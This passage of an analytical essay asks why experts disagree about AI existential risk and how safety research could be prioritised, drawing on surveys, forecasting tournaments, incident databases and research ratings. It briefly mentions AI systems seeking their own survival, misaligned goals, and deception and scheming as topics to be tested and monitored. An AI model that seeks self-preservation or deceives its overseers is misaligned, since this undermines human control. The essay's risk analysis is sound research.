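In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for evidence that concern comes from knowledge. He emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers.

Respondents rated how well they knew four AI safety terms. One was *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Another was *scalable oversight*, meaning ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Most respondents (63%) had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name.

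The respondents least familiar with safety research were also the least concerned about risk. Among those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people could always turn off an AI system that behaved badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some skepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than from rejecting it.

The causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. The correlation was also fairly weak, at −0.23 between familiarity with instrumental convergence and the view that people overstate catastrophic risks, so familiarity explained about 5% of the variation in that view. The most concerned respondents knew slightly less about standard machine learning than the others, so if knowledge produces concern, it has to be knowledge of a particular literature.

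Field also ran an experiment in which he randomly gave each respondent one of four short readings. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention existential risk. If ignorance of the arguments explains skepticism, the warnings should have raised concern more than the article did. Opinions barely moved after any of the readings. This is some evidence against Field's explanation, but only 87 people reached this part of the survey, or about 22 per reading, so he could have missed a moderate effect. The result is also weak evidence about the effect of years of study, because the readings took only five minutes.

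Field acknowledges that people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply. Most of the safety researchers in his sample came from the fellowship program that funded his work.

### The forecasting tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Karger and colleagues ran in 2022 for the Forecasting Research Institute, gave skeptics much more time with the arguments. The participants were specialists and superforecasters (generalists chosen for their record of accurate predictions). They first made forecasts alone, then spent months exchanging arguments and revising their answers, and were rewarded for persuading others.

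Grace and colleagues report the median probabilities of human extinction from AI by 2100:

| Group | Median | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10% to 0.75% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1.00% to 4.03% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49% to 10.00% |
| General existential risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9% to 14.0% |

The AI experts' median estimate of the risk from AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. Specialists in other dangers also gave a much higher estimate than superforecasters did, so the gap does not come only from AI experts favoring their own subject. But people who agree to spend months on existential risk may be unusually worried about it, whatever their specialty.

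Debate hardly narrowed the gap between the two groups, even though both had seen the same arguments. Unfamiliarity with the arguments therefore can't be the main reason for the superforecasters' low estimates.

The institute later checked the forecasts that had come due by 2025. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall, and both underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The specialists' higher estimate is some support for the view that their concern rests on knowledge. But across all the questions, people with high estimates of existential risk did not forecast more accurately than people with low ones.

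Superforecasters no longer seem to expect slower progress than experts do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, participants predicted when AI would complete 80% of software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert said 2030. So someone can expect very fast progress and still think extinction is unlikely. Forecasts of AI's abilities can test whether people understand the technology, but not whether they are right about what it will do to humanity.

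### Why debate did not settle it

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), a smaller follow-up from the same institute, looked for the source of the disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 22 people with opposing views to work together for eight weeks, a method called *adversarial collaboration*. At the end, the concerned participants, all specialists, gave a median probability of 20% for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The skeptics, mostly superforecasters, gave a median of 0.12%.

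The participants searched for *cruxes*, the events by 2030 that would most change their minds. They expected one of the best cruxes they found to close only about 1 percentage point of the 20-point gap. So even people trying to resolve the disagreement could think of little near-term evidence that would resolve it.

The two groups' estimates were much closer over a longer period. The skeptics gave a median 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, such as by causing extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being. This question also covered more kinds of harm. Part of the dispute therefore seems to be about how soon severe harm could come and what form it would take. Someone who expects it centuries from now may see little reason to move researchers to the problem today.

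Neither study shows which group is right. The follow-up's organizers chose participants for their disagreement, so its 20-point gap is not an estimate of how far specialists and forecasters differ in general. But both studies make it unlikely that ignorance alone explains the skeptics' views. They are also consistent with a selection effect, in which people whose outlook makes AI catastrophe seem plausible are more likely to specialize in it.

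### Sex, region, discipline and employer

A survey's result can also depend on who responds. In 2023, women were about 66% as likely as the average researcher to answer AI Impacts' survey, and those who did tended to expect less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. Correcting for their lower response rate would change the result little, because women made up only about one in ten of the researchers. If their average estimate were 5 points lower than men's, the correction would lower the overall average by less than 0.2 points.

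Region has the opposite effect. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia were 84% as likely as average to respond. They expected human-level AI sooner and gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so a representative survey would include more of them and find somewhat more concern. Seniority made little difference.

Where experts work may matter more, but the evidence is thin. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers at AI companies and universities, 20 of whom named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more skeptical than company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. Company researchers may know more because they see unreleased systems, or they may have joined their companies because they expected AI to be transformative.

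In Field's survey, people in industry agreed slightly more than academics that catastrophic risks are overstated. Only about 18 of his respondents worked in industry, so the difference could be due to chance. In 2023, AI Impacts found that the median probability was at least 5% among both industry and university researchers. Its surveys probably include too few people from the leading AI companies, because these companies now publish less at the conferences where it finds respondents.

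Risk estimates also varied with employer, discipline and gender in older studies of other hazards. Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic (1992), in *Intuitive Toxicology*, found that toxicologists in industry considered chemicals less dangerous than those in universities and government did. Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993), in *Politics and Scientific Expertise*, found that life scientists saw more risk in nuclear energy and waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. University scientists also saw more risk than those who worked for private laboratories or as business consultants. In a later analysis with Slovic, Barke and Jenkins-Smith found that women in the physical sciences judged nuclear risks to be higher than their male colleagues did.

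The physicists probably knew more about reactors and the life scientists more about what radiation does to the body, so knowledge could explain some of the difference between disciplines. It is less likely to explain why toxicologists with similar training disagreed depending on who employed them. Companies may attract people who are comfortable with chemicals, or people may come to share their employer's view. In both cases, the people closest to the industry were less concerned. The direction of the bias therefore depends on which specialists a survey recruits, whereas the circularity argument assumes that specialists will be the most worried.

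### Does the ranking change, or only the level?

If one group's estimates of expected harm are all higher than another's by the same factor, the factor cancels out and the benchmark shares stay the same.

Much of the disagreement in the tournament was about the total risk of extinction rather than AI's share of it. Superforecasters put the total risk of human extinction by 2100 at 1%, and specialists put it at 6%. For extinction caused by AI, the AI experts' estimate of 3% was about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. But the shares were closer, at 50% of the specialists' total and about 38% of the superforecasters' total. These shares are rough, because medians for separate risks need not add up to the median for the total. Both groups considered AI the largest source of extinction risk.

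The difference matters much more when the taxonomy includes both extinction and everyday harms. Suppose extinction would cause 10,000 units of harm, and everyone accepts that other AI risks have a combined expected harm of 100 units. At the superforecasters' 0.38%, extinction has an expected harm of 38 units and a benchmark share of 28%. At the AI experts' 3%, these rise to 300 units and 75%. The choice of group would then decide whether most safety research should be about extinction.

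AI Impacts' 2023 survey provides some evidence on how researchers rank less extreme risks. In it, 1,345 researchers rated how much concern 11 scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. False information, such as deepfakes, came first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern, followed by the manipulation of public opinion (79%). Dangerous groups making powerful tools and authoritarian rulers controlling their populations each had 73%, and rising inequality had 71%. Bias ranked sixth, just above a powerful AI system with the wrong goals causing a catastrophe.

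The order was similar in 2024, when false information had 83% and the two scenarios about AI systems with the wrong goals had 46% and 43%. Portfolio also reports a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern, but a person can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about something else.

The 272 risk experts had similar concerns. Their top five included disinformation and the loss of consensus reality but not misalignment. Both groups worried more about people misusing AI to deceive, attack or control others than about AI systems pursuing the wrong goals. This agreement is some evidence against circularity, because most AI researchers don't study these risks. But news coverage could have influenced both groups, and AI Impacts asked about "concern," which combines how likely a scenario is with how bad it would be.

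In the survey of 75 safety and governance researchers, average estimates were so similar across scenarios that even the small difference between policy specialists' and technical researchers' estimates could reverse the scenarios' ranking.

Published comparisons of AI researchers by sex, region and employer mostly cover their estimates of extinction risk or the speed of progress. They don't show, for example, whether women rank fraud above weapons or whether company researchers rank bias lower than academics do. AI Impacts has released the anonymous answers from its 2023 survey, and Saeri and colleagues have released their panel's data, so researchers could compare the rankings by whichever of these characteristics the data include.

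## Whether another yardstick would be neutral

Three other measures could replace experts' estimates of risk: ratings of the research itself, records of past harm, and the views of the public and of people harmed by AI systems. Each avoids some of the problems with expert estimates, but the results still depend on who produces them and what those people count as harm.

### Rating research directly

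For the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked specialists to rate areas of research instead of risks. They divided technical safety research into 105 areas under 20 headings, starting from a published review and consulting about 15 experts. They then invited 515 researchers, beginning with the authors of papers they had chosen as examples of each area. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 took part. The respondents picked the headings that matched their expertise and said how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 5, with two statements about each area:

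- *Importance:* solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage.
- *Tractability:* about $10 million of extra funding over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

Multiplying the two averages gives a "promise" score of up to 25. The table shows the five highest-ranked areas.

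| Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Tests for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
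| Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

This approach has two advantages over a risk-based benchmark. The tractability statement is about extra money, so a good answer takes diminishing returns into account. Nobody has to decide which risk an interpretability paper belongs to, because respondents rate interpretability as a method.

The ranking depends on the budget, though. Respondents rated controlling who can access AI systems and how at 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability, which put it 44th. It might have ranked much higher if the question had specified a budget of $100 million.

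The ranking is also fragile. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and if one of them had answered 3 instead of 5, that area would have dropped to sixth. The promise scores don't measure amounts, so a score of 20 doesn't mean an area is twice as valuable as one with a score of 10. A respondent could strongly agree that solving a problem would "significantly" reduce risk whether they expected a reduction of 10% or 90%.

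O'Brien and colleagues left 29 areas out of the ranking because fewer than three people had rated them. These included all 20 areas under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy, including ways to limit the concentration of power. The team had spread its invitations fairly evenly across the headings, but many respondents were machine-learning academics. The definition of severe harm may also have contributed, since an AI hiring system that illegally rejects thousands of applicants might never cause 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. A funder who saw only the ranking could easily mistake missing ratings for low ones.

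Circularity remains a problem, because people rated their own specialties and were often invited for having published on them. The survey was anonymous, so O'Brien and colleagues could not check whether respondents favored their own work. They suggest asking respondents for their field next time and including it in the analysis.

The survey's summary describes tests for dangerous capabilities and other leading areas as "undercapitalized relative to risk." But the survey measured neither the money each area receives nor the size of any risk. Its evidence includes comments from five of the 31 respondents who favored this kind of work, who said the main obstacle was a lack of money for talented staff. The survey also left out policy work, so it can't show whether technical research is the best use of the money. The safety leaders who met in February 2026 doubted that it was.

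### Counting incidents

Incident databases collect reports of harm from AI, mostly from the news. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) combined three of them: the AI Incident Database, the similar AIAAIC, and a news monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). After merging duplicates and removing reports without actual harm, they had 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026. A language model sorted these into the same 24 categories that the panel of 272 experts rated, and its labels closely matched a person's on a sample of 100. Malicious use made up 43% of the incidents. Failures of AI systems themselves, the domain that includes misalignment and dangerous capabilities, made up 13%.

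The choice of database changes these figures. MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which uses only the AI Incident Database, puts malicious use at 35% and system failures at 22%. Discrimination and toxic content form the third-largest group. The tracker's labels also come from a language model, and MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study that compared them with human judgments on 10 incidents.

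In the tracker, 329 of the 426 incidents of malicious use were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. These 329 made up about 27% of all incidents, so a benchmark based on incident counts would assign them more than a quarter of safety research. It would assign almost none to socioeconomic and environmental harms, since the MIT AI Risk Repository lists no more than three such incidents in any year. Yet this domain contains three of the five risks to which the panel gave more than a 10% chance of catastrophe even with mitigation: power centralization, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment.

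The panel may have exaggerated these risks, but the databases would probably miss much of the harm even if the panel was right. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) lists six conditions for an incident to enter a database:

1. The harm occurs and is detectable.
2. Someone recognizes that AI caused it.
3. Someone makes a record, and the record survives.
4. The record reaches a person who reports it.
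5. The database picks up the report.
6. The report fits the database's definition of an incident.

Small biases at each step compound. Suppose a dramatic harm has a 90% chance of passing each of six steps and a gradual harm has a 50% chance. About 53% of dramatic harms would enter the database, but only 1.6% of gradual ones. Gradual harms would have to be 34 times as common as dramatic ones to appear in it equally often.

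According to the framework, incidents are most likely to enter a database if they are sudden and obviously related to AI, and if their victims are outspoken, well-resourced people in English-speaking countries. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a review of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that subtle persuasion and growing dependence on AI rarely produce a reportable event. AI conferences publish very little on such harms, and a benchmark based on incidents would understate that neglect.

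Trends in the databases are hard to interpret for similar reasons. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that public interest in AI leads to more reports, while each incident may attract less coverage as AI becomes routine. TIME notes that reports of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025, while there were more reports of harm from people's interactions with AI, including psychosis linked to ChatGPT. The counts alone don't show whether the harm changed or only the coverage.

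Companies could fill some of the gaps, but they rarely report their own failures. Allmendinger and colleagues examined 1,901 incidents involving companies that file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and found that the companies themselves had reported fewer than 2% of them. The law requires these companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Their filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of incidents of damage to society, such as disinformation and power centralization. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that this kind of damage rarely costs the company anything, because no single victim can sue over it. A benchmark based on companies' financial risks would therefore leave out much of the harm to everyone else.

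Incident databases can't include a catastrophe that hasn't happened, so human extinction has a share of zero in a benchmark based on incidents. But the absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence that the risk is small. Even if the chance of a catastrophe were 21.5% in every five-year period, the panel's highest estimate for any risk, there would be a 62% chance of ten years without one. AI systems are also much more capable than they were for most of the past decade, which makes the record even less informative.

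### Asking the public and the people affected

Peter Slattery, one of the researchers behind the expert panel, says in MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) that the people best placed to reduce AI risks are not those most likely to suffer from them. This is a reason to let the public help decide which risks matter most.

A literature search found no poll from 2025 or 2026 that asked the public to rank specific AI risks, though some probably exist. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* is the closest result, but it reports a self-selected Harvard audience's estimates of only one risk, so it can't show where people would rank that risk among others.

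Even a good poll would have weaknesses as a benchmark. Most people learn about AI risks partly from the news, which is also the main source for incident databases. If a poll and a database both put fraud first, they might simply reflect the same coverage.

A poll can also hide severe harm to a small group. In a representative sample of 1,000 people, a group that makes up 2% of the population has about 20 members. If all 20 named wrongful arrests caused by facial recognition as their greatest concern, that risk would get 2% of the answers and rank far below a nuisance that 30% of people chose.

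Surveying affected groups separately would avoid this, and Silva gives a reason to think these groups' priorities would differ from the field's. Silva draws on the philosopher Sylvia Wynter, who argued that modern Western thought treats the well-being of a wealthy white elite as if it were the well-being of humanity. As an example from AI safety, Silva quotes Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. When an interviewer asked him about dangers such as biometric surveillance, he replied that other issues would stop mattering once everyone was extinct. Someone who has already been wrongfully arrested could accept Tegmark's estimate of extinction risk and still want more research on surveillance.

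Silva also objects that AI companies write their safety policies internally, without consulting the public. Silva names two policies that do cover discrimination. Nvidia's includes large-scale unlawful discrimination, and Cohere's includes discriminatory outcomes from ordinary use.

People who have suffered a harm know what it did to their lives, and they may notice effects that researchers haven't considered. But they usually don't know how common the harm is elsewhere, and they have no special knowledge of how likely an unprecedented disaster is. Many people never find out that an algorithm rejected their application, so they don't know they were affected. Others, such as children, can't easily speak for themselves. None of the 1,331 incidents in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* includes a child's own account, because every report came through a journalist, a regulator, a company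 or someone involved in a lawsuit. Future generations can't answer a survey, although extinction would prevent them from ever existing.

### Value judgments in measures of severity

Any benchmark that covers different kinds of harm needs a way to compare them. A count of incidents weights every incident equally, as a poll does with its respondents. The MIT AI Risk Repository scores the severity of incidents for 13 categories of harm, but someone still has to decide how scores compare across categories.

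Two surveys of AI experts imply very different dollar values for a death. O'Brien and colleagues' threshold for severe harm works out to $100 million per death, while the panel's threshold for catastrophe works out to $100,000. Neither team presented its threshold as an exchange rate between deaths and money, but anyone who wants to add the two together has to choose one.

Suppose experts expect AI-enabled weapons to kill 1,000 people over the next five years and AI-enabled fraud to cost $10 billion, and suppose each risk gets half of the research.

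| Value of preventing one death | Harm from weapons | Harm from fraud | Benchmark share for weapons | Skew ratio for weapons | Skew ratio for fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $0.1 billion | $10 billion | 1% | 50 | 0.5 |
| $100 million | $100 billion | $10 billion | 91% | 0.55 | 5.5 |

Researchers seem to spend far too much time on weapons if each death is valued at $100,000, and to neglect weapons if each death is valued at $100 million. The two risks are equally serious at $10 million per death. The experts' forecasts are the same in both rows, so better forecasting would not settle which risk deserves more work.

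Rights are even harder to compare with deaths. The panel's scale put an authoritarian takeover at the same level as anything up to a million deaths. Someone who has lived under a dictatorship might rate a takeover much higher, and someone else might think no political change is as bad as a million deaths.

Another choice is how much to count future people. If extinction killed 8 billion people, the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% would imply about 30 million expected deaths. If it also prevented 800 billion people from being born, and each of those lives counted as much as a present one, the expected loss would be about 3 billion lives. A benchmark that counted future people this way would assign almost all research to extinction risk unless the other risks were also enormous.

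Expected harm also treats a certain loss and a small chance of a huge one as equal if their averages match. One risk might kill 1,000 people every year, while another has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of killing a million. Some people would prioritize preventing the rare disaster because it could destroy the institutions that a society needs to recover. Others would rather prevent the certain deaths.

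The probability of the rare disaster is a question of fact, not values, but for AI catastrophes it may be one that nobody can answer reliably.

### Are catastrophe probabilities too unreliable to use?

In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base decisions on estimates of extinction risk from AI. They consider three ways in which a forecaster could justify such an estimate:

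- *Past cases.* Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Nothing in the past is similar enough to extinction caused by AI.
- *A reliable theory.* Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they understand the physics and have observed thousands of small impacts. No comparable theory describes technological progress or how governments will respond to it.
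- *Personal judgment.* Forecasters can ask people to trust them because their past predictions were accurate. But skill at predicting elections may not carry over to extinction, and the estimates vary enormously. In the 2022 tournament, the top quarter of AI experts gave at least 12%, while the bottom quarter of superforecasters gave estimates close to zero.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a track record can't show whether someone exaggerates rare risks. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never reports a number below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000, but the error would make little difference to their average score. It would take around 100 million forecasts to show which of the two was better under one common scoring rule, and around a trillion under another.

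Those numbers apply when the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, roughly 100,000 forecasts would be enough, because their scores would be identical on 99% of the questions and luck on those would cancel out. That is still far more than a forecaster is likely to make.

Some scoring rules encourage exaggeration. The forecasting site Metaculus uses a rule that gives an infinite penalty to a person who assigns 0% to something that then happens. A forecaster who isn't sure whether a risk is 0.01% or 1% therefore has a reason to report the higher number. Narayanan and Kapoor also make a version of the circularity argument. They admit that there are reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, but find them less persuasive.

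The essay is mainly about policies that restrict people's freedom, such as limits on releasing AI models for anyone to use. Narayanan and Kapoor think governments must justify these policies to the public in terms that reasonable people can't reject, so the burden of proof is on those who want restrictions. They also compare some arguments about extinction to Pascal's wager. If the loss of all future generations counts as almost infinitely bad, even a tiny probability of it outweighs everything else, and nobody can show that the probability is not tiny.

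One commenter on the essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary, or that they would make extinction more likely, as the essay claims. Their argument about the burden of proof answers part of this objection, but that argument applies much less to research. A foundation that pays for work on extinction instead of fraud doesn't restrict anyone's freedom, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts may help private decision makers.

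Defenders of forecasting also point out that people who avoid numbers still make judgments about probability. Calling a risk "negligible" is a forecast, and a vague one, because people disagree about what the word means. A funder who rejects all estimates of extinction risk and budgets from incident records has in effect forecast a probability of zero, and has no better evidence for it than the forecasters have for theirs.

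Sometimes a rough estimate is enough. If a funder would make the same grant whether the risk was 0.1% or 10%, expert disagreement within that range doesn't matter. The objection is much stronger when the decision depends on the number, as in the earlier example, where the choice between superforecasters' and AI experts' estimates decided whether extinction should get most of the research.

Another commenter said it is unclear what doing nothing about AI risk would mean, a problem that better forecasting would not solve. For an asteroid, experts can estimate the chance of extinction if nobody tries to prevent it. But AI companies try to make their systems controllable as part of building a useful product, so two forecasters may disagree about a probability because they have imagined different amounts of safety work.

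The argument is less damaging to some of the panel's estimates. The estimates cover only five years, and many of the harms, such as $100 billion in losses, have some basis in existing data. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves consider economic effects a better subject for forecasts. After 2030, researchers will be able to check at least some of the panel's predictions, whereas a forecast of extinction could never be confirmed.

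### Ways to make the benchmark fairer

One remedy is to report several benchmarks side by side. For four of the panel's risks, the available evidence looks like this:

| Risk | Panel's severity ranking | Panel's top concerns | Incident records | IAPS ratings of research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | In the top five | In the top five | Few incidents | Related tests hold three of the top five places |
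| Power centralization | In the top five | Second | Very few incidents | Too few ratings |
| Fraud and scams | Outside the top five | Outside the top five | About 27% of incidents | No area on fraud among the top 15 |
| Discrimination | Outside the top five | Outside the top five | Third-largest group, together with toxic content | Too few ratings |

The table shows that fraud's importance depends on the measure. It also lets people easily cite whichever column supports what they already believe. Agreement between the panel and the IAPS survey doesn't count as two independent pieces of evidence, since both drew on people who work on AI risk.

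A second option is to balance the panel, with fixed numbers of safety researchers, ethicists, forecasters and people from affected groups. This would stop one community from dominating by answering in greater numbers, but whoever chooses the proportions would still influence the result. If a panel consisted equally of AI experts who put the chance of extinction at 3% and superforecasters who put it at 0.38%, the average would be 1.7%. With four experts for every superforecaster, it would be 2.5%. Publishing each group's answers separately would let readers see how much the groups disagree.

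Balance makes more sense for judgments of severity than for estimates of probability. An epidemiologist probably knows more than a random member of the public about how likely an engineered pandemic is, but not about how many lost jobs are as bad as one death. O'Brien and colleagues recommend public surveys or workshops to bring in other people's values. Researchers could use these to set weights and ask specialists only for probabilities.

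Researchers could also publish the weights they use, as medical researchers do with the disability weights in DALYs. In the example of weapons and fraud, a reader who disagreed with $100,000 per death could substitute another value and recalculate the shares. It would help even more to publish the *break-even weight*, which is $10 million in that example. Two people who value a death at $1 million and $5 million would then know that they rank the risks in the same order, even though their skew ratios would differ. Publishing weights takes little work and requires no new survey, but it doesn't settle whose weights a public funder should use.

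The most cautious remedy is to draw only the conclusions that every benchmark supports. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly recommend that governments adopt policies that work across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The commenter who said that uncertainty cuts both ways also wanted the policies to work if the risk is high. In research, methods that help with several risks might pass this test. For example, a better way to find hidden behavior in a model could reveal both discrimination and deception.

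Taken literally, though, this rule requires every benchmark to support a conclusion, including benchmarks that can't detect the risk in question. Incident records would rule out any conclusion about extinction, and the IAPS ranking would rule out any conclusion about fairness because too few people rated fairness. It would be better to count only the benchmarks that could have detected a large risk if there was one. For biological weapons, that excludes incident records. The panel rated the category that includes biological weapons among the three most severe risks and chose it most often as a top concern, and the IAPS respondents ranked tests for such weapons second. These results are reasonable support for a large benchmark share, but they don't show that researchers neglect biological risk, because the number of papers on it depends heavily on the counting rule.
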